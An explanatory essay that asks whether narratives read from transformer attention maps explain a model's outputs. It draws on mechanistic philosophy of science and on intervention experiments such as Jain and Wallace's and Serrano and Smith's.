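# Stories read from attention maps: do they explain what a model does?

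## What is an attention map, and what story is read from it?

An attention map, sometimes called an attention pattern, is a table of numbers that researchers extract from a neural network as it processes one input. Each number, an attention weight, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much one position in the input draws on another in a single attention operation. Researchers draw the table as a heatmap or as two columns of words joined by lines of varying strength (Zhao, Chen et al., *Explainability for Large Language Models*, 2023). Almost every current language model uses attention.

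People who look at an attention map usually read a sequence of events from it: first the model attends to this word, then it processes that one, then it gives its answer. An attention narrative is an account of this kind that somebody reads from the maps when they already know the output. Whether it explains anything depends first on what the numbers in a map are.

### From text to a prediction

A language model splits its input into tokens. Many tokens are whole words, but one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on interpretability tools for non-experts. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its layers revise that vector in turn. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state, or activation.

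Most language models today are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each layer in a transformer adds its output to the vector it received, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes the stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed.

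Each layer has two parts. A small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works within a single position, and attention moves information between positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same division. The attention part consists of several heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel and add their results to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often study because it is small, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. A position in such a model can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

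After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A final step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To continue a prompt, the model uses the logits at its last position.

### The arithmetic of one head

A head computes three vectors for every position, a query, a key and a value. Each is just the residual stream at that position multiplied by a matrix of numbers that the model learned in training. As a handy shorthand, people often describe the query as what a position is looking for, the key as what it advertises, and the value as what it hands over.

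To find out how much position *i* draws on position *j*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j*, meaning that it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides this by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key. (Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that very large dot products would stall learning.) The result is a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores for position *i* into weights, by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values stacked into Q, K and V, the whole operation is

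Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

and the attention map is the softmax term. V is not part of it.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the last position has scores of 2 for the first token, 1 for the second and 0 for itself. Raising *e* to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds together 0.67 times the first token's value vector, 0.24 times the second's and 0.09 times the third's. The output matrix maps this sum back into the space of the residual stream.

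Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would have given the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. So a weight of 0.67 means that the first token scored higher than the others, not that it was a good match in absolute terms. And since the weights must sum to 1, a head still assigns all of its weight when no token in the text is useful.

### Where a head attends and what it carries

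Elhage and colleagues regrouped these matrices in a way that matters a great deal for reading maps. The queries and keys work only as a pair, and together they settle where the head attends. This is the QK circuit. The value and output matrices also work as a pair. They settle what the head carries from the attended position and what it does on arrival, and this is the OV circuit. Write xⱼ for the residual stream at position *j*, and aᵢⱼ for the weight that position *i* gives it. The head's output at position *i* is then

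Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V xⱼ)

where W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. The weights do not enter the bracket. One could keep every weight in the map and swap in a different W_O W_V, and the head would produce something else entirely while its heatmap stayed the same.

In the very small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a single head can help predict both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head must therefore also favour "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". An attention map for "keep in" would show a sensible link from "in" to "keep", but it would not show the boost to "bay", which happens in the OV circuit.

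The same paper proposes a thought experiment in which we run a model once, save all its attention maps, then run it again with those maps frozen. If the model has attention but no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so we can trace each token's effect by multiplication and addition. But this calculation also requires matrices that are not in the maps.

### One list of weights or fifteen thousand

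Attention maps were simpler to read in the models of the 2010s, and Jain and Wallace describe the standard set-up in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). A recurrent network reads a text word by word and produces a hidden state for each word. One attention layer gives each state a weight, and the weighted sum goes to a final layer, which outputs a class such as "negative review". These maps were simpler because there was only one list of weights, one step before the output. In their example, a heatmap of a hostile film review highlights the word "waste", and a reader could easily conclude that the classifier called the review negative because of that word.

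A transformer has no such list. For a prompt of fourteen tokens, each head in GPT-2 small produces 105 weights, because the first position can draw only on itself, the second on two positions, and so on up to fourteen. The model has 144 heads, which makes 15,120 weights, and 2,016 of them belong to the last position, which yields the next token. Most heads are also several layers before the output. After a head in the third layer adds something to the residual stream, nine more layers can amplify it, cancel it or leave it unused. So anyone who wants to tell a story from a transformer's attention maps must first choose which maps to use.

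### Mary, John and the drink

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". The prompt comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who found that across 100,000 sentences of this form, the model ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time. At the last position, three heads in the late layers put on average 0.59 of their attention weight on the correct name. One can easily read an attention narrative from these weights: the model attends to "Mary", works out who got the drink, then outputs "Mary".

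Only the first clause of that story describes something in the maps, and it overstates what they show. Only a few of the model's 144 heads attended to "Mary", and the narrator picked them out already knowing the answer. In the same run, at the same position, other heads put their weight on the second "John". If the model had answered "John", a narrator could have pointed to those heads' maps instead.

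Nothing in the map corresponds to "works out who got the drink". A map contains only weights between positions, not operations, and the weight on "Mary" is compatible with many operations. The head might copy the name towards the output, or it might lower the name's score, as two heads in this model do. Wang and colleagues point out that a much cruder procedure is enough to get the right answer: list the names, strike out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. This procedure requires no grasp of drinks or recipients, and it gives "Mary" as reliably as working out who received what. A person who finds the description about the drink more natural will read it into the map.

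The story also adds an order to the steps. All heads in a layer run at the same time, at every position, so a single heatmap has no before and after. Layers do run in sequence, so a head in layer 3 could influence one in layer 9, but the maps don't show whether it did. Often the "first" and "then" of the story follow the order in which a person would solve the problem.

The story is interesting only if the model said "Mary" because those heads attended to "Mary", though people who tell it often leave the "because" unstated. This is a claim about what the model would have said if the attention had been different, for example if the 0.59 had been 0.1 or the weight had gone to "store". A map comes from a single run, so it doesn't show what would have happened in those cases.

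These gaps don't make the story false, and some of it may well be right. Late heads that copy a name are part of what Wang and colleagues found, but they had to change the model's internals to find this out.

### How the habit arose

Reading stories from attention goes back to machine translation, where it was much more reasonable. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a recurrent network that translated English into French. Earlier networks had to compress a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length, and they did badly on long sentences. With attention, the network computed a new set of weights over the English words for each French word it produced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted these weights as grids of grey squares, with English along one side and French along the other.

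Their commentary on one grid is already an attention narrative. The network had translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne". It aligned "zone" with "Area", they wrote, "jumping over the two words" in between, and then looked back one word at a time to complete the phrase. This story had two supports that the one about Mary lacks. The network really did produce its French words one after another, each with its own row of weights, so the order of events was in the data. And anyone who knows both languages can check which English word a French word renders. (Even so, each weight applied to a hidden state that also carried information about the neighbouring words.)

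Researchers still plotted attention in the transformer, but without most of that support. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, as a "side benefit", self-attention, in which the positions of a text draw on one another, "could yield more interpretable models". In an appendix they plotted two heads that the caption described as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", the linking of a word like "its" to the noun it stands for. They based this label on where the heads attended. Later software, such as the open-source tool in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), let anyone browse the heads of a large model.

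Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues made the labelling systematic that same year in *What Does BERT Look At?*, a study of Google's language model BERT. They called attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning. They treated the word with the largest weight in each of BERT's 144 heads as that head's prediction, and compared the predictions with sentences that linguists had annotated by hand. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best rule of the form "always pick the word two places to the left". Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7% for the best such rule. A third correctly identified what a pronoun or repeated mention referred to in 65% of cases, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based program.

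These accuracies are striking for a model that nobody had taught any grammar. Clark and colleagues also reported that no single head did well at syntax as a whole, and that for some relations the best head barely beat the fixed rule. The accuracies measure only where a head attends. Calling one "the direct object head" suggests that its job is to find direct objects, which can easily lead readers to a story in which BERT finds the object, works out what was done to it, and answers accordingly.

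Jain and Wallace objected to this kind of step in 2019, though they were studying older recurrent classifiers. They found that very different attention weights often led to nearly the same prediction, and cautioned against highlighting the words "responsible for" an output and "constructing just-so stories on this basis". The phrase comes from Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about how the leopard got his spots and the camel his hump. Every detail in these tales fits the outcome, but no other evidence supports them.

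Researchers have continued to read attention scores as a measure of importance despite the warning against it. A physics paper, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), reports that this reading is still typical. It acknowledges the dispute but still bases its interpretation on the scores. The textbook-length *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) lists interpretability among the advantages of attention, on the grounds that the weights show which positions "the model considers relevant".

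### Changing the model instead of reading it

Attention maps can suggest hypotheses about a model, but according to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), finding out which components drive its output requires an intervention. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or internal quantity, made to see what depends on it. One kind, ablation, removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an uninformative one, such as its average over many inputs. Another, activation patching, replaces an internal activation with the one from a run on a different input.

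Lincroft and colleagues illustrate patching with two landmarks. An experimenter saves an activation while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", inserts it at the same place while the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda, in their guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), prefer this to setting activations to zero. An activation may hold several kinds of information at once, for example that the text is English and that it concerns the Colosseum, and zeroing it disturbs them all. With patching, the experimenter can test for one kind of information by choosing two prompts that differ only in that respect.

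*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) shows how far a good-looking attention map can mislead without such tests. It studies models that assess pain from the faces of sheep, two of which produced explanations. One of these two had the higher score, cleanly organised attention maps and fluent text, and the researchers admit that they would have reported it as a success on the usual evidence. Removing its cross-attention, the part that connects one kind of input to another, lowered a measure of agreement by only 0.010. Even this result was ambiguous, because the attention could have merely duplicated information available elsewhere. Only a separate intervention test showed that this model's explanations were meaningless, while the less impressive model's were not.

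## What must a story about a model show to count as an explanation?

An attention narrative can be a story and still count as an explanation. Textbooks explain how a nerve cell fires by telling what happens first and what that leads to, and *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes the mechanistic explanation of neural networks as something like a "causal narrative", in which parts act on one another until they produce the output. But a story can take this form and still be false or leave out the steps between input and output. Philosophers of science have developed a standard for telling explanations from such stories, mostly with neurons and proteins in mind, and some interpretability researchers now apply it to language models.

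### Parts and what they do

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to an end condition. Entities are parts, such as a receptor on a cell, and activities are what the parts do, such as binding or opening. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts, what each one does, and how they are organised and interact to produce the behaviour.

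Machamer and colleagues put unusual emphasis on a mechanism's activities. They point out that penicillin cures pneumonia through what it does, not just by being present. If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, the explanation is in the arrows, and an arrow is a gap if nobody can name the activity it stands for. They find such a gap in biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of how cells make proteins. The diagram included the energy supply and the place where proteins form, but no step that could put amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order.

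A story without gaps can also be wrong. In 1954 James Watson, adapting an idea of George Gamow's, proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes, that each amino acid falls into the hole it fits, and that neighbours then bond into a chain. This explained the order of amino acids in a protein and was easy to picture. But biologists soon found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, hardly differs between species whose DNA differs a great deal, so its holes could not have produced those species' very different proteins. Machamer and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make something intelligible whether or not it is correct. So when a heatmap and a short story make a prediction feel understandable, that feeling is not evidence that the story is true.

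### How it might work and how it does work

Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, separates accounts that reproduce what a system does from accounts that explain it. Ptolemy's epicycles predict where the planets will appear, but they don't explain why planets move. Craver calls such an account a phenomenal model. (His "models" are descriptions that scientists build, not neural networks.)

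His main case is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse of a nerve cell. Their term for the sodium current is

G_Na m³h (V − V_Na)

where G_Na is the membrane's maximum conductance for sodium and V − V_Na measures how far the voltage is from the point at which sodium would stop flowing on balance. The quantities m and h vary with voltage and time, and Hodgkin and Huxley had a picture of what they might stand for. Three particles in the membrane must each move into place before sodium can pass, and a fourth can block the way. If m is the probability that any one of the three has moved, and h the probability that the fourth is not blocking, then m³h is the probability that the way is open.

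The equations fitted the data very well, and the two men won a Nobel Prize for the work. Yet they insisted that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. They had used two variables for sodium because two made the curves easier to fit, and they thought quite different equations would probably have predicted the pulse just as well.

Craver calls the particles a how-possibly model, a conjecture about parts and activities that would produce the behaviour if they existed. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that do produce it. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way.

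The crude procedure of striking out the repeated name is a how-possibly model for the prompt about Mary and John. A programmer could write it in a few lines, and it would almost always pick the name to which GPT-2 small gives the higher probability. That agreement does not show that GPT-2 small keeps a list or strikes anything out, and the correct answer does not show that the model worked out who got the drink.

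### "Then it processes Y"

Craver calls an account with gaps a mechanism sketch. A sketch may mark a gap with an empty box or a question mark, or hide it behind what he calls a filler term, a word that indicates an activity without giving any detail about it. His examples are "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce", "process" and "represent". The middle step of the typical attention narrative, "then it processes Y", uses one of these terms.

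Filler terms are harmless if everyone remembers that they are placeholders, or if specialists can replace them with something they understand, as biologists can with "coding" in DNA. When people forget that the terms are placeholders, Craver writes, they have "only an illusion of understanding".

Saying that "the model processes Y" rules out very little. A head that attends to Y might copy Y towards the output, lower Y's score, pass on the fact that Y occurred earlier, or write something to the residual stream that no later layer uses. The statement is true in all of these cases, though they have very different effects on the answer. "Works out who got the drink" also leaves the operation unknown, though it sounds more specific, because it names only the result that the operation is supposed to reach.

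"Attends to" is a better term because it has an exact technical meaning. A writer can replace it with the softmax arithmetic and a number such as 0.59. It becomes a filler term when writers use it in its everyday sense of noticing something and taking it into account. That sense includes a claim about what the model did with the content of the attended position.

Around 1970, Bertil Hille and others proposed that ions cross the membrane through protein channels with gates that open and close. Hille recalled that at the Biophysical Society's annual meetings, prominent scientists routinely asked anyone who said "channel" to state first that the word had no mechanistic implications. They stopped asking as researchers isolated the proteins, determined their sequence, recorded from single channels and altered them by mutation. Craver draws from this history a list of signs that a part is real: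 it has a stable set of properties, several independent methods detect it, researchers can use it to change other things, it exists outside contrived laboratory conditions, and it matters to the behaviour in question.

### What would have happened otherwise

Craver relies on the philosopher James Woodward to distinguish causes from mere correlates. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) says that an explanatory relationship is one we could in principle use for manipulation, because it tells us how one thing would change if we changed another. Hitchcock and Woodward speak of answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". We need not be able to make the change in practice, as long as the explanation is right about what would happen.

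In Woodward's barometer example, falling air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm, so the reading predicts the storm without causing it. To check this, Woodward imagines choosing readings with a random number generator and nailing the dial in place at each one. Whether a storm occurred would then not depend on the reading.

The attention weight on "Mary" might accompany the right answer in sentence after sentence without contributing to it. The prompt contains "Mary" once and "John" twice, and this difference could affect both the weight and, by some other route, the output. Testing new sentences would not settle the matter, because a new sentence changes both at once. The experimenter would have to keep the sentence the same and set the weight directly.

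Woodward also limits what counts as an intervention. To test whether X affects Y, an intervention must change X, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with other causes of Y. A drug trial breaks the second condition when patients learn they are in the treatment group and recover partly because of hope. Researchers who set a head's output to zero risk a similar mistake, because zeroing disturbs other things too.

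### Five demands on the story about Mary

Taken together, these texts yield five demands on an attention narrative. Each calls for its own kind of experiment.

1. The named part exists. "The model attends to 'Mary'" does not name a part. The narrator has to say which heads are meant. Heads are at least there in the architecture, which is more than Hodgkin and Huxley could say for their particles. But a narrator who speaks of "the heads that find the recipient" has grouped them by a role, and by Craver's criteria the group is a real part only if its members keep their relevant properties from one input to the next and more than one method picks them out.

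2. Its operation is specified. As with penicillin, it is not enough to say that the head is there and where it attends. "These heads read the name they attend to and raise its logit" would meet this demand. It is also a claim that could turn out false.

3. The output depends on it. If someone intervened on the weight that these heads give "Mary", or removed what they add to the residual stream, "Mary" should lose ground to "John".

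4. Each step depends on the one before. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, imagines that whenever a chemical signal reaches a nerve cell, the membrane around the receptor trembles slightly, with no further effect. One could then say that the signal arrives, the membrane trembles, calcium enters, and the cell releases a signal of its own. All of this happens every time, in that order, but the trembling leads to nothing. In the same way, a head in an early layer might attend to the second "John" and a head in a late layer to "Mary" on every sentence, without the late head using anything from the early one. So the word "then" makes a claim of its own, and tests of each head's effect on the output do not cover it.

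5. The range of inputs is stated. Woodward allows that a generalisation can explain even if it holds only within a certain domain, but then we need to know the domain. Craver also wants to know when the behaviour fails to occur. Someone who understands the action potential can say why a poison that blocks sodium channels prevents it. Someone who understands why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" should likewise have something to say about prompts with three names, or with "he" in place of the second "John".

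Stories read from attention maps don't fully meet any of these requirements. They come closest to meeting the first, once the person telling the story has picked out the heads.

### Faithful or merely plausible

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) answered Jain and Wallace's criticism of attention partly by pointing out that "explanation" has several meanings. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Some researchers would call a plausible story an explanation even if it isn't faithful.

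Wiegreffe and Pinter cite two definitions that require only plausibility. Cynthia Rudin defines explainability as a plausible reconstruction of a decision process that need not be faithful. Mark Riedl compares a machine's rationale to the stories people invent to justify their past actions, which are plausible but may not accurately describe what went on in their brains. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if we accept these definitions, we cannot dismiss an attention-based explanation on the grounds that other weights would have given the same prediction. We would have to ask people whether they find it convincing, which Jain and Wallace did not do.

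This is a fair point about words, and plausible rationales do have uses. If a classifier highlights "waste" in a film review, a reader can check whether the review really is hostile, but this doesn't show how the classifier works. Wiegreffe and Pinter also mention studies in which rationales written after the fact increased users' trust in a system. That is worrying if the rationales were only plausible, because people would trust a faulty system just as much if its rationales were equally convincing. Nor does Rudin recommend settling for the weaker standard. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's own account, Rudin considers interpretability more desirable than explainability, though harder to achieve. Someone who defends the story about Mary as merely plausible has also given up its causal claim, that the model produced "Mary" because its heads attended to "Mary".

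*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes a weaker, behavioural form of faithfulness from a stronger, explanatory one. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. The strike-out procedure is highly behaviourally faithful to GPT-2 small. Whether it is also explanatorily faithful depends on the activations in the model's layers.

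### What "mechanistic" promises

Calling an explanation "mechanistic" does not guarantee that it meets the standard. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found researchers using the word in four ways. Two are mainly about who did the work or which field it belongs to. The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers causal mechanisms at the level of a network's intermediate representations. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals, including its weights and activations. Attention maps are internals, so a story read from them is mechanistic in the broad sense even if no one has tested it.

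Some researchers want a still narrower definition, under which an explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate how much this requires with induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns. Given "ABABA", these heads attend to the token that followed an earlier "A", and the model predicts "B". A full explanation would also have to show how the model detects that the text is a repeating pair, and how attending to the earlier "B" leads to predicting another. They note that most early work in the field does not meet this standard, and that few researchers have adopted it so far.

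Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Model-level explanations concern the network itself, not the product built around it with prompts and tools. Ontic explanations refer to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions. Causal-mechanistic explanations trace a chain from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. The story about Mary is model-level, but it has a gap at the step where the model is supposed to work something out. It is also hard to falsify, because almost any experimental result is compatible with the model having worked something out.

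Even careful causal work can leave an explanation incomplete. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many researchers treat an explanation as finished once they have located a component that affects the behaviour, without saying what operation it performs. Similarly, cognitive neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits were involved in speech, but understood them better only after proposing specific computational steps for the circuits to carry out.

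Researchers had found that certain middle MLP layers in a GPT model carry factual information. Peter Hase and colleagues showed that this does not necessarily make changing those layers a good way to edit the model's facts. Vilas and colleagues, who give this as an example of what can go wrong, suggest that the layers' role may have been misdescribed, since nobody had spelled out step by step how the model produced the fact. In terms of the five demands, the output depended on the layers, but nobody had specified how the layers operated. Vilas and colleagues cite the study by Wang and colleagues, the source of the Mary prompt, as a good example of breaking a circuit down into parts that each have a function.

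### Is the standard too strict?

Every explanation leaves things out. Nobody explains a nerve cell atom by atom, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say that complete explanations of complex systems would be burdensome and counterproductive. "It attends to 'Mary', then outputs 'Mary'" may be a good summary of what the model does, with the tedious details left out.

Craver agrees that an explanation must leave things out. He writes that a complete description of a mechanism would be useless to human beings, and that how much detail we want depends on what we are asking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he denies holding that more details are always better. But he also maintains that once the question is fixed, which details are relevant to it is an objective matter. If GPT-2 small answered "Mary" just as reliably when John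 gave away a book, the drink would be irrelevant and a good explanation would omit it. A story that mentioned only the attention to "Mary" would omit something relevant if the answer depended on "John" occurring twice.

An explanation may also use one word for a series of steps, as long as someone can supply the steps on request. Biologists say that DNA is "transcribed" into RNA, and they can list the steps that the word abbreviates. Machamer and colleagues call an abstract description of this kind a schema. A sketch, by contrast, has missing pieces that nobody can yet supply. When an attention narrative uses the word "processes", the narrator usually knows no steps that it abbreviates.

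More detail would not make the story an explanation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that one could write out an entire language model as a single enormous mathematical function. That description would be complete, but useless for explaining why the model does what it does in a particular case. They warn against a "Re-description Fallacy", the mistake of thinking that describing what a model does as matrix multiplication or next-token prediction settles a question about its causal mechanisms.

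The harder problem is to say which details and parts are the right ones. Franklin-Hall argues that the mechanists have not done so. Her main example is a deliberately silly explanation of why a nerve cell releases a chemical signal when it receives one. The explanation divides the cell into four chunks along its length. The incoming signal changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on to the fourth, which releases the outgoing signal. Although this account is true and causal, we learn almost nothing from it.

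Yet the quarter-neurons pass Craver's tests for real parts. Ordinary instruments can measure their properties, and changing one can change the others. They exist in healthy cells, and the properties that matter are as stable as the behaviour of the whole cell. Craver also holds that a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and if setting off the behaviour of the whole can change what the part does. Quarter-neurons pass this test too. Franklin-Hall objects that if philosophers rule them out because biologists don't divide cells that way, they are only reporting which explanations scientists approve of, not saying what makes those explanations good.

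The same example is easy to build in a transformer. We can divide the twelve layers of GPT-2 small into four blocks of three and say that the prompt changes the output of the first block, which changes the output of the second, and so on until the fourth block produces "Mary". The blocks exist, and their weights specify what each one computes. The output depends on every block, each block depends on the one before, and the account holds for any prompt. It meets all five demands but doesn't help anyone understand why the model produced "Mary".

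Counting how many what-if questions an explanation answers doesn't solve the problem either. In another 2016 paper, *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall doubts that early versions of Woodward's theory could show a high-level explanation to be better than a low-level one. If more answers always made an explanation better, the best explanation of GPT-2 small would be the full list of its weights, because we can use them to calculate the result of any change.

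Franklin-Hall concludes only that the mechanists' account is "a story half-told", not that it is wrong. Her objection also offers little support for attention narratives, because the four-block account fails by meeting the demands in an unhelpful way, whereas the story about Mary doesn't meet them. The objection does show that the five demands are necessary but not sufficient, since a story can meet them all and still pick the wrong parts or the wrong amount of detail.

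What an explanation lacks may depend partly on the question it is meant to answer. The four-block account doesn't explain why the model said "Mary" and not "John", since it would read the same if the model had said "John". Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and hold that the right level of precision always depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who must guarantee how a safety-critical system will behave may need a very precise explanation, while a rougher one might be enough for someone who only wants to monitor or steer the model.

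## Does the answer change when the attention is changed?

If a classifier called a film review negative because it attended to the word "waste", its answer should change when its attention is shifted to other words. Three pairs of researchers tested claims like this in 2019 and disagreed about what the results meant. They worked mostly with recurrent classifiers, whose single list of attention weights is easy to overwrite.

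Jain and Wallace began the dispute by testing whether attention weights explain predictions. They reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained models on seven classification tasks, including judging film reviews and deciding whether a hospital discharge summary carried the diagnostic code for diabetes. They also trained models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

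### Attention and other measures of importance

One of the other measures was the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input for one word changes slightly. Another was leave-one-out, which measures how far the output moves when a word is deleted and the model is run again. For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and by each measure, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This statistic is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs, so a τ of 0.4 means they agree on 70% of pairs.

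In the recurrent models, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and class. With leave-one-out, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Jain and Wallace also built simpler models that processed each word separately before the attention layer. In those models, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

This contrast suggests that the problem comes from the recurrent hidden states, which also carry information about neighbouring words. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020) gives the example of a state at "movie" that comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". A heatmap shows a high weight on that state as a high weight on the word "movie", even though the state also includes information from the other two words.

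Low correlations can also come from noise. Most words in a long text hardly matter, so their order in any ranking is largely arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On nearly every task, those two measures agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 or more on average. Jain and Wallace also granted that neither measure is the ground truth about a model, and that nobody has established how high the correlation should be.

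Later work makes this half of their case look weaker. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the debate, describes a study in which Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods. The methods all agreed with one another only slightly, and Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods is not a test of an explanation. If the other methods disagree among themselves, a poor match with one of them is only weak evidence against attention.

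### Different weights, same verdict

In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace replaced only the attention weights in each trained model, leaving its hidden states and output layer unchanged.

The first test randomly reassigned the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times and measured the median change in the output. In many texts where one word had a very large weight, the shuffling made almost no difference. For the review with "waste", the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive, and the median change was 0.006.

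They then used an optimisation procedure to search for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between two lists of weights by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical lists and 0.69 for lists that put all their weight on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. For the hostile review, it found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Someone who saw only the new heatmap could just as easily conclude that "was" had caused the negative prediction.

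The output layer in these classifiers is linear, so the raw score it computes from the weighted average of the hidden states equals the weighted average of the scores that the states would get on their own. Suppose a text has three words whose states would score −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Any attention weights will then give a score between −4.7 and −4.5, and a probability between 0.009 and 0.011, so no attention map could change the verdict. Real models may be similar. Tutek and Šnajder, as summarised by Bibal and colleagues, found that all the input words in such models have roughly the same influence on the prediction.

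In the diabetes task, by contrast, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal when the model had classed a patient as diabetic, and the search could find only weights close to the originals. Jain and Wallace think that a few words in these summaries are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops when the attention moves off them. Summaries that the model classed as negative contained no such words, and very different weights worked just as well there. So the claim that the model predicted diabetes because it attended to certain words could have been right, though Jain and Wallace regard this case as an exception.

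### Removing the largest weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, an independent study from about the same time, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim. They asked only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors that the attention layer receives, not the words of the text, because hidden states mix information from many words.

Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon by rating, with five or ten classes per dataset. The main design applied attention first to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences. Serrano and Smith set one of the final attention weights to zero, scaled up the others so that they again summed to 1, and checked the output. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

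Attention did fairly well in the simplest comparison. Zeroing the largest weight usually changed the output more than zeroing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were nearly equal. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even where the weights differed by 0.4. In 84 to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because the final attention layer typically covered ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that the evidence is often spread over a document. For example, several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify its topic.

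Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another until the class changed. If attention ranks the vectors by importance, removing them from the top down should change the class after only a few removals. Removing them in order of attention weight often took fewer removals than removing them at random. Ordering them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually took fewer still. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the documents. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Serrano and Smith don't treat the gradient order as the right answer, since finding the smallest set of weights whose removal changes the class would mean trying every subset. But any set smaller than the one found by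 the attention order shows that the attention order missed the smallest.

In models with one attention layer over all the words of a document, only a few of the hundreds of weights were large. Yet Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the weights before the decision flipped, so the few words that appear dark in a heatmap of such a document often had not decided the outcome.

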